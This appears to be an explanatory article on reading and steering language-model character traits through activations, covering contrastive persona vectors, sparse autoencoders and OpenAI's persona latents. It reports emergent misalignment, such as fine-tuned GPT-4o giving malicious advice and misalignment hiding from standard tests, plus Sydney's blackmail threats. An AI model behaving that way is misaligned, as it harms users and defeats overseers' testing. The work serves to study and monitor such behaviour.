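# Sparse autoencoder latents and contrastive directions as readouts of model character

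## What it means to read a trait from a model's activations

A language model's character is the set of dispositions that show across its answers, such as honesty, flattery, caution or hostility. People usually judge it by reading what the model writes, but researchers can also look for a trait in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers from which it computes each word. One method compares the activations when the model displays a trait with those when it displays the opposite. Another trains a separate network to break activations down into a large dictionary of recurring patterns, which people then search for entries associated with a trait.

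Researchers are interested in such measurements partly because chatbots have changed character unexpectedly. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 took on an alter ego called Sydney, declared love for users and threatened blackmail, and xAI's Grok, which for a brief period sometimes called itself MechaHitler and made antisemitic comments. Measuring a model's activations might reveal such a change earlier, or in conversations that nobody reads.

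### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Any character traits the model displays are expressed through this repeated prediction.

The model is a stack of layers that keeps one vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each layer adds to that vector the output of an attention step, which draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward step, which works on that token alone. This running sum is called the residual stream, a view of the architecture that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes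 it as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds its result to. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into scores for each possible next token.

An activation here is the content of the residual stream for one token at one layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so an answer of 200 tokens produces 6,400 activations, or about 26 million numbers. That is too many for anyone to read one by one, so some rule has to summarize them.

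### Directions and projections

A list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as three numbers fix a point in ordinary space. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent some property. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In the version in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept the model is encoding at that moment. If this is right, it makes sense to ask how much of the flattery vector is in the sum, whatever else the sum contains.

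The projection measures this. Suppose a model had only three numbers per token and its direction for flattery were (3, 0, 4). That vector has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a unit vector, one of length 1: (0.6, 0, 0.8). To project the activation (2, 7, 1) onto it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up, an operation called the dot product:

0.6 × 2 + 0 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The activation (5, 7, 5) gives 3 + 0 + 4 = 7, so it extends further along the direction and counts as the more flattering of the two. The middle value, which is 7 in both activations, makes no difference because a projection discards everything except the extent along one line. The projection's units have no meaning by themselves, so a projection of 7 is high only in comparison with other responses from the same model at the same layer.

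Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity near zero, so a value near zero is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

The linear representation hypothesis has roots in older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that one set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on the early tests but under 30% on a larger one. They distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, that some features are. The strong form is false because language models encode some features in other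 ways, such as the days of the week, which they place on a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because a counterexample shows only that one particular feature isn't linear. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind needs to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

The best illustration in their survey is a 2023 study by Nanda and co-workers of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of an activation's entries fitted to labelled examples, detected whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers instead used a probe to detect whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The activations did represent the board, but by player rather than by color. Probes for "sycophancy" or "evil" could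 run into the same problem, because these are human words for traits and a model may well sort behavior differently.

The choice of layer also matters. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviors, including sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal, in a 28-layer model, where both reading and intervening worked best at layer 15. It is not yet known why the middle layers do better than the last, which is especially puzzling because the theoretical arguments for linear structure apply only to the last layer.

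### What a trait readout is for

A trait readout is a number that researchers compute from a model's activations and use as a measure of how strongly the model expresses a trait. In the simplest case, they score one response by averaging the activations over its tokens and projecting the average onto the trait's direction. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes taking the projection at the last token of the prompt, so that an operator could flag a reply before the model writes it.

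Repeating the measurement at each turn shows how the model changes over a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this with a direction that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default assistant persona. They simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models, 100 for each of four subjects. The projection stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing help. It drifted far toward the role-played end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

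The content of the latest user message predicted where the next response would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but it hardly predicted the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). The drift may therefore reflect where the user has taken the conversation as much as any change that has built up in the model, such as a gradual loss of character.

In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play a role in the first turn, then gave it a harmful request in the second. The first turn's projection onto the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves 73 to 85% of the variation unexplained. The axis measures distance from the default persona, which can reflect traits other than harmfulness. The angel and demon roles, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

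A readout can also describe a whole model. Researchers run the same prompts through a model before and after further training, average the readout for each version, and take the difference. Doing this to find out what changed inside the model is called model diffing.

### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and miscellaneous web text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or on rewards from a grader that scores the model's answers. It adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that determine all of the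 model's computations. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant with a consistent manner, and customers use it to adapt a finished model to a narrow job. Because the weights change, the same prompt produces different activations after fine-tuning.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task can change its character broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code framed as educational produced it. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, as they report in *Persona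 Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on the car-maintenance advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank, while the original model had suggested freelance work. The effect varies across models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicates it in GPT-4o but cites a 0% rate from insecure code in Qwen3-32B, while *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four model families it covers, including a Qwen3 model much larger than Qwen3-32B. Researchers found the best-known persona latents, including OpenAI's toxic-persona latent, while looking for the cause of emergent misalignment.

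Ordinary testing can miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and gave it 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation as a remedy. On the standard questions, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they added a system prompt that resembled the coding data, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions. This is some reason to look inside the model, but activations also depend on the prompt, so a trait that doesn't show in the answers may not show in the activations either.

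### Steering as a test of cause

A readout establishes a correlation. If hostile answers come with high projections, the direction may encode the hostility that produces those answers, or it may just as well encode something that tends to accompany hostility, such as talk of crime or the quoted speech of villains. Lee and colleagues describe this as the difference between forming a representation, so that the property can be decoded, and using it in later computation, which decoding alone cannot establish.

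Steering tests whether a model uses a direction to produce its behavior. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing, *h* ← *h* + *αv*, where *h* is the activation, *v* the direction and *α* the strength, and observe how behavior changes. Wang and colleagues found that adding the toxic-persona latent's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made it give misaligned answers, and that subtracting the direction in the fine-tuned, misaligned models suppressed such answers. The subtraction result is more informative because it suggests that the models' existing bad behavior depended on the direction, whereas the addition result shows only that a push along the direction is enough to cause bad behavior.

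Pushing the activations too hard breaks the text, so Wang and colleagues capped the strength to keep incoherent answers to at most 10%. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) concedes that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument". A large push may also give the activations values they never take in normal use, and the model's behavior is then poor evidence about how it normally behaves.

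Lu and colleagues partly avoid this with a gentler intervention. They changed an activation only when its projection on the Assistant Axis fell below a threshold, and then raised the projection to that threshold, which they took from the range of projections they had already observed. On prompts that push a model to play a harmful character, the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general ability. This is decent evidence that the axis has a causal role at ordinary strengths.

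### Naming the trait before or after

Methods differ in how they find a direction, but once researchers have one, they can project onto it and steer with it in the same way. To find a contrastive direction, researchers name a trait, collect responses that show it and responses that show its opposite, and subtract the mean activation of the second group from that of the first. A persona vector is a contrastive direction that software builds from a written description of a trait. The contrastive method is supervised because labels determine which direction it produces.

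A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an unsupervised network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction and a strength for every token. Someone names a latent only after the dictionary is finished, by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

In practice, the distinction is less clean. Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary without labels, but they relied on human judgment later, when they picked out the persona latents by comparing models they already knew to be misaligned with the original, and by steering and using a grader to score misalignment. For the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues named 275 roles in advance, but they did not set up the analysis to look for likeness to an assistant. That emerged as the main line of variation among the roles, and they built the contrastive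 direction afterwards.

Five considerations determine which readout suits a given purpose. The first is whether it can detect unanticipated traits. A contrastive direction exists only for a trait that somebody thought to name, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may contain a latent for one that nobody did. The second is accuracy, or how well a readout separates responses that show a known trait from those that don't. The third is whether a high reading reflects the labeled trait or something correlated with it. The fourth is whether a direction built on one version of a model still measures the same thing after more training has changed the activations. The fifth is the compute and human effort required. A contrastive direction needs new examples for every trait, while a dictionary needs a large training run and then a good deal of human reading.

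## How a contrastive direction is built and read

Computing a contrastive direction takes a simple subtraction. Nearly all the work is in getting the model to produce answers that show a trait and answers that show its opposite, and checking that it did. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this work in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and later studies mostly follow their procedure with small changes.

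The arithmetic predates Chen and colleagues' work. In 2023, Turner and colleagues steered language models by adding vectors to their activations, Li and colleagues did the same to get more truthful answers, and Zou and colleagues named this line of work representation engineering. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues described contrastive activation addition, which takes the difference between activations at the two possible answers to a multiple-choice question. Chen and colleagues applied the same subtraction to free-text answers and had a language model write the prompts.

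### Getting the model to act out a trait

The researcher gives a strong language model the name of a trait, a short description and a template to fill in. Lu and colleagues used this method for 240 traits and print their template in full. It requires five pairs of instructions, 40 questions and a scoring rubric. In the sample pair for "impolite", one instruction is to be harsh and not soften the language, and the other is to stay polite even when giving a true opinion. The questions must give the trait a chance to show without asking for it. "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" is a good question because an acerbic character and a diplomatic one would answer it differently.

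The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five pairs of instructions to collect 400 answers from a small Llama model, while Lu and colleagues collected 2,400 answers for each side of each trait. Which model writes the instructions doesn't seem to matter much. *PERSONA* (2026) compares several models and finds that even instructions from a small open model produce directions that steer Llama 3 8B well.

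### Filtering, averaging and subtracting

Models do not always follow these instructions, so a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which builds a direction for altruism, keeps a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scores at least 50 and its opposite scores below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a score of at least 50 for coherence, which keeps garbled text out of the averages.

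A cutoff of 50 is lenient. Under the rubric in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the judge gives 50 or more when the trait is at least somewhat present, so answers scoring 49 and 51 could end up on opposite sides although they barely differ. Lu and colleagues were stricter and kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of prompts gave scores 50 or more points apart.

The choice of judge made little difference to the directions in one study. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built directions for four traits twice, once with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and once with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two versions of each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93.

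Next, the researchers run the model over the finished answers and record its activations. They average these over the tokens of each answer, leaving out the instruction and the question. *Persona Matters* also computes versions from the prompt's tokens, either all of them or only the last, but uses the answer average in its experiments. Averaging each answer separately gives long and short answers the same weight.

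At each layer, the direction is then

*v* = (1/*n*⁺) Σ⁺ *h*(*x*) − (1/*n*⁻) Σ⁻ *h*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is the mean activation over the tokens of answer *x*. The first sum runs over the *n*⁺ answers that show the trait and the second over the *n*⁻ answers that show its opposite.

Because both groups answer the same questions, anything that depends only on the question appears in both averages and largely cancels. Less of it cancels if the filter removes answers to different questions from each group, which is a reason to filter in pairs, as *Persona Vectors in Games* does. The effects of the instructions do not cancel. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the instruction is still in the model's context when the researchers record the activations, so the direction may partly encode having been told to behave in a certain way.

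### A direction and a reading in three dimensions

Suppose that a model has only three numbers per token, and that a researcher wants a direction for impoliteness. Under the rude instructions the model gives three answers, whose mean activations are (5, 1, 4), (7, 3, 6) and (3, 2, 2). The judge scores them 85, 90 and 10, because in the third the model stayed polite. The filter drops that answer, and the other two average to (6, 2, 5). Two answers under the polite instructions, (3, 2, 3) and (5, 0, 3), both pass and average to (4, 1, 3). The direction is

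(6, 2, 5) − (4, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 2)

If the third answer had stayed in, the rude average would have been (5, 2, 4) and the direction would have been (1, 1, 1). That is little more than half as long as the direction computed without the third answer, and it points a slightly different way.

The direction (2, 1, 2) has length 3, so its unit vector is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Now the model writes a new answer, with no instruction about manners, and its mean activation is (5, 3, 4). Its projection is

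(2 × 5 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 3 = 7

The researcher needs reference points to interpret the new answer's projection of 7. The average rude answer projects to 8 and the average polite one to 5, so the new answer lies two-thirds of the way from polite to rude.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, builds such reference points into the scale by setting the average of the negative examples to −1 and that of the positive examples to 1. The new answer's reading would then be about 0.33. Zero on this scale is only the midpoint between two exaggerated performances, and a model's ordinary behavior could lie anywhere. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third, neutral set of prompts as a reference for scoring a model from 0 to 100 on each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions.

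### Choosing a layer

The subtraction gives a separate vector for every layer, and researchers usually choose the layer where steering changes behavior most. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B, and Lu and colleagues use the middle layer. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried several layers for dozens of traits. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Within a model, the best layer varied little between traits, which supports the common practice of using one layer for all of them. These results concern steering, and the best layer for reading a trait could be different.

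### How the elicitation shapes the direction

Different ways of getting a model to act out a trait lead to different directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers also released copies saved at many points in its training. They worked mainly with the model before fine-tuning, so they replaced the instruction with a description of a character called Alex, and each question with the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet. For each of four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), they combined 20 situations with five phrasings of the description, which gave 100 generations per persona. They tested the directions by steering on 20 other situations, with ten continuations each.

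For evil alone, they also elicited the trait by having the model continue a dialogue in which Alex had the next line, and by having it continue a story. They built a fourth direction from the pooled answers in all three formats. They then steered with each direction and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results in all three formats. Without steering, the average score for evil was 1.6 out of 100. The description-based direction raised it by 12.8 points, the story-based one by 12.2, the dialogue-based one by 9.9 and the pooled one by 12.4. Every direction worked in every format, except that the dialogue-based one had no statistically significant effect on stories.

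Even so, the cosine similarity between any two of the three single-format directions was below 0.5, meaning they were more than 60 degrees apart. They were much closer than two random directions would be, but an answer could still project high on one and low on another.

The directions also produced different kinds of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the steered answers using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. Harm as a means to an end was the most common under every direction. Wounded pride appeared more often with the description-based direction, and idealism more often with the dialogue-based one. The dialogue-based direction rarely produced cruelty for pleasure, but when the researchers repeated the experiment on another open model, Apertus-8B,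 cruelty for pleasure was more pronounced with that direction. The elicitation method therefore seems to influence which facet of a trait a direction captures, but these results don't show that a given method brings out the same facet in every model.

The best method is also unclear. On OLMo-3, dialogue gave the weakest direction when GPT-4.1-mini did the filtering and scoring, but the strongest when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did both. On Apertus, each format responded most strongly to the direction built from that format, while on OLMo-3 this was true only of descriptions. Someone who wants to monitor chats still has some reason to elicit the trait in chats, since the readings will come from chats.

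Braun had found a similar pattern in an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. He built directions for 36 behaviors using seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Directions for the same behavior had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type of prompt produced directions that steered clearly better than the rest. Some of this spread arises because he recorded some activations just before the answer and others at the answer, and the model predicts different text at those two positions.

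He found that if a behavior was easy to steer with one type of prompt, it was usually easy to steer with the others too. But the agreement was much weaker for individual test questions, and for some pairs of prompt types it was negative. Two directions can therefore steer equally well on average while affecting different answers, so successful steering alone is weak evidence that they would give the same reading for a particular conversation.

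Collecting more answers would not solve this. To measure how quickly a direction settles, Braun compared directions built from fewer examples with the one built from 500 pairs. With multiple-choice answers and no instructions, 150 pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most behaviors. When the prompts included instructions and the model had not yet answered, ten pairs were enough for most behaviors. By that standard, the 100 generations in the OLMo-3 study are probably plenty, but a different set of prompts could still produce a different direction.

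### When a model cannot or will not act out a trait

The method works only if the model can act out both poles of the trait. A direction for patience requires impatient answers as well as patient ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not extract any direction from the earliest saved copies of OLMo-3, which wrote incoherent text or failed to express the persona. Most traits became extractable very early in training, but humor barely appeared even by the end. The model may have represented a trait before it could act it out, and the method would not have detected the trait at that stage.

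The performance does not have to be reliable, however. In the comparison of formats, 72% of generation pairs passed the filter with descriptions and only 14% with dialogue, but the dialogue-based direction still steered the model. Directions from saved copies with low pass rates could also steer as strongly as those from later copies. A few good examples seem to be enough to build a working direction, provided that the filter selects them.

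The method also requires the model to comply with instructions to show the trait. Zeng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b refused whenever the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, so they had no positive answers to average. Without the filter, the refusals would have gone into the positive average, and the calculation would still have returned a vector, but one that had more to do with refusing than with evil.

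A model that refuses to demonstrate a trait may still represent it. Zeng and colleagues obtained a direction from a related model that did not refuse, and it had a substantial effect on gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b sometimes went back to refusing during its written reasoning. They withheld the direction and its source examples because of the risk of misuse. Refusal still limits the monitoring of well-guarded models, which may be least willing to demonstrate the harmful traits that people most want to measure.

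### An audit of 53 traits

Most studies of persona vectors cover a handful of traits, but Zeng and colleagues studied 53 in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They took 17 traits from the work of clinicians, 8 from elementary teaching and 9 from agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks on its own or alongside other agents. The other 19 were general traits, including sarcasm, optimism and the Big Five.

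They sorted the traits by the model's score without steering and its average gain across layers at the strongest steering setting, both on a judge's 100-point scale. A trait was "natural" if the model scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. It was "steerable" if the model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10. It was "intractable" if the model scored below 70 and steering added no more than 10, or if the method produced no usable contrast.

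| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| All | 53 | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 6 |

Evil is one of the five intractable general traits in gpt-oss-20b. It is the only intractable trait that Zeng and colleagues name, but they leave it out of their own count because they had no positive answers for it.

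Most of the natural traits are desirable in an assistant. All nine agentic traits, including resourcefulness, collaboration and ethical conduct, were natural in both models. Patience, gentleness, peacekeeping, respect, dependability and adaptability in teaching were also natural in both, as were six clinician traits: empathy, noticing strain in the relationship with a patient, containing strong emotion, admitting mistakes, humility about what one knows, and trustworthiness.

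Steering affected exaggerated or unwelcome styles the most. In Qwen3-8B, the biggest gains were for hyperbole (42 points), impoliteness (41), rigid adherence to protocol (39), hallucination (39) and over-identification with a patient (37). In gpt-oss-20b, they were for hyperbole (46), playfulness (40), excessive validation (35), sycophancy (33) and overconfident interpretation of a patient's remarks (30).

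A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable. These were the six natural traits and an exploratory stance, which was steerable. Zeng and colleagues describe this as agreement on 16 of 17 traits, with all ten undesirable traits steerable. Including the exploratory stance, that would make eleven steerable traits, but their table lists ten steerable traits and one intractable trait.

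The labels also depend on the questions. The sample question for humor is "Tell me a joke", and almost any model will answer it with humor. Humor is among the most natural traits of gpt-oss-20b, and steering toward it lowered the score by 27 points. Similarly, any competent assistant will give a resourceful answer to a question about how to proceed with a stalled project. A high score without steering may therefore show that a model can display a trait when the question calls for it, rather than that it has a standing disposition to do so.

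Zeng and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Gpt-oss-20b judged all the answers in the main experiment, including its own, although its scores followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on three traits. The researchers also did not steer with random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model in general rather than from the specific direction. The labels are fairly insensitive to the choice of thresholds. Moving the 70-point cutoff by five points in either direction changed no labels, and moving the 10-point cutoff by five points changed at most ten per model.

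The audit measures how well directions steer, not how well they read. A trait can be "intractable" because it yields no direction, as with evil in gpt-oss-20b, or because its direction fails to change the model's behavior. A direction that fails to steer might still distinguish answers that show the trait from answers that don't. A natural trait leaves little room for steering upward, but a fall in its reading could be a useful warning that a model has become less patient or less honest.

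Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two directions at once, for all 171 pairs of general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one trait prevailed in 67, and both fell well below the level they reached alone in 40. All 40 were pairs of steerable traits, such as anger with evil. The two directions were more alike in these pairs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24, than in the pairs where both traits stayed strong (0.13). The angle between two directions is therefore a poor predictor of how the traits combine in behavior.

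## How a sparse autoencoder yields persona latents

Researchers run the model on ordinary text, without asking it to act anything out, and record its activations. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct those activations, then look for character traits among the latents the SAE learned.

A sparse autoencoder also treats an activation as a sum of concept vectors, but it adds the assumption that only a few concepts matter at any one token. A word in a soup recipe might involve food, English and instructions, but not bankruptcy law. Without this assumption, there would be no way to recover the concepts from the activation. A model may encode far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so endless mixtures of all those concepts could produce the same activation. Limiting each mixture to a handful of concepts leaves far fewer possibilities.

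### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

An SAE computes a score for every latent from the activation, sets nearly all of the scores to zero, and uses the rest to rebuild the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the version that OpenAI later applied to GPT-4o. Its encoder is

*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*))

and its decoder is

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

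The activation is *x*, and *b* is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The encoder multiplies *x* − *b* by the matrix *E*, which has one row for each latent, to give each latent a score. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, leaving the list of strengths, *z*. Each column of the matrix *D* is one latent's direction, the vector that researchers add when they steer with that latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results.

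Training adjusts *E*, *D* and *b* to reduce the reconstruction loss,

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the activation's entries and those of its reconstruction. The loss has no term for meaning. People can make sense of many latents afterwards, presumably because recurring subjects and styles are an economical way to rebuild activations, but a low loss does not guarantee this. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly from a single latent each, and would reveal no structure at all.

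Earlier SAEs had no fixed *k*. They set only negative scores to zero and added a penalty to the loss, equal to the sum of the strengths times a constant. The penalty shrinks strengths that ought to be large and gives researchers only indirect control over how many latents are active. TopK sets that number directly and needs no penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructed more accurately than the older design with the same number of active latents.

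TopK activates the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much information the token carries. Some of the weaker latents on a simple token may therefore be active only to reach that number. The variant in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets the number vary between tokens, and with 32 active latents on average it reconstructed the activations of two small models more accurately than TopK did. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compare five variants that share an encoder-decoder design but enforce sparsity differently. They also find that some latents do not reappear when they retrain an SAE from a different random start.

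### Splitting a toy activation

Suppose again that a model has only three numbers per token. An SAE for it has four latents, keeps the top two, and has an offset of zero. The latents' directions are

- latent 1: (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- latent 2: (0, 1, 0)
- latent 3: (0.8, 0, −0.6)
- latent 4: (0, 0.6, −0.8)

People have labeled latent 1 "flattery" and latent 2 "cooking". Now the model writes a gushing reply about a user's soup, and one token has the activation (3.4, 2, 3.7). To keep the arithmetic simple, let each row of the encoder equal the latent's direction, so that a score is just a projection:

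- latent 1: 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5
- latent 2: 1 × 2 = 2
- latent 3: 0.8 × 3.4 − 0.6 × 3.7 = 0.5
- latent 4: 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 3.7 = −1.76

TopK keeps the 5 and the 2. The decoder then computes

5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 4)

The reconstruction differs from the true activation by (0.4, 0, −0.3), a squared-error loss of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The SAE has split the activation into five units of flattery and two of cooking, leaving out a small remainder that latent 3 would have covered.

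The example also shows how a latent's strength differs from a projection onto a contrastive direction. Latent 3 has a projection of 0.5 but a strength of zero, because two other latents scored higher. Projecting onto a contrastive direction gives a value for every token, but any one latent in a large dictionary has a strength of exactly zero on nearly all tokens. In a real SAE, the encoder's rows also diverge from the latents' directions during training, so even an active latent's strength may not equal the projection onto its direction.

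### Dead latents and lost detail

In large dictionaries, many latents stop activating early in training and never recover. These dead latents cannot serve as readouts. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures, and they cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. They largely solved the problem by starting each encoder row as a copy of the latent's direction, as in the toy example, and adding a small second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

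Even a large SAE can fail to capture much of the information a model uses to predict text. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. A trait could also be encoded in the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, in which case no latent would show it.

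### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the residual stream at the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the text predictor that OpenAI turned into the chatbot. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active on each token. They trained it on one pass through 136 billion tokens of text similar to the base model's training data.

The dictionary is smaller than the one for GPT-4, but it was trained on more than three times as much text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens instead of 64. The longer stretches probably help with persona latents, since 64 tokens may be too few to establish what kind of character is speaking. Wang and colleagues note that many of the latents they ended up with track a property of a long passage, such as sarcasm, and are often active on individual words that have no obvious connection to that property.

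They chose the base model because they expected the representations behind the model's surprising generalization to have formed before any fine-tuning. They then applied the dictionary, unchanged, to the chatbot and to every fine-tuned version of it. Each latent has the same encoder row throughout, so its readings are comparable across models. But as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a fixed dictionary can only show which existing latents became more or less active, because it has no latent for anything that first formed during fine-tuning.

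### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues began the search with models they already knew to be misaligned. Their advice datasets covered eight subjects, and GPT-4o wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused emergent misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not.

**Measuring the change.** They collected activations on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. About a quarter concern health, and others ask for unethical advice, ask what the model would do with great power, or come from a user in distress. They ran the SAE on every token except those of the system message, and averaged each latent's strength over all tokens and prompts. For latent *i*, the change is

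Δ*ᵢ* = (mean strength after fine-tuning) − (mean strength before)

A rise can mean that the latent is active on more tokens, that it is stronger where it is active, or both.

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and ranked the latents by the result. Eight of the models were trained on obviously wrong answers, each in a different subject, and the ninth on insecure code. A latent's number is its rank, so the toxic-persona latent, #10, had the tenth-largest increase. They report that a single misaligned model would have been enough to rank the most relevant latents at the top.

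**Steering with 1,000 candidates.** A latent's activation can rise without affecting the behavior, so they tested each of the top 1,000 latents by adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at every token. They used a steering strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical length of an activation at that layer. In their experience, 0.4 was a good compromise between producing a visible effect and keeping the text coherent.

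A GPT-4o judge then rated how evil the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score is the percentage rated 4 or 5. Only plainly malicious or illegal content, such as a wish to enslave people, qualifies for these ratings. The researchers replaced garbled or off-topic answers, refusals and obvious satire with new answers.

Some directions garble the text at a strength that leaves it coherent for others, so a single strength does not test every latent fairly. For each of the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that kept incoherent answers within their 10% limit.

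**Keeping and naming ten.** They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect and checked that subtracting each one reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Only then did they interpret them. They read the web pages and chats on which each latent was most active, had OpenAI's o3 model suggest descriptions, and listed the tokens that the latent's direction makes more likely. The ten are:

| Latent | Label | Typical text |
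|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice that urges reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Reports of what someone said sarcastically |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer exchanges |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
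| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many pop-culture series |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction/narration | Narrative of mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Events that a story plays down |
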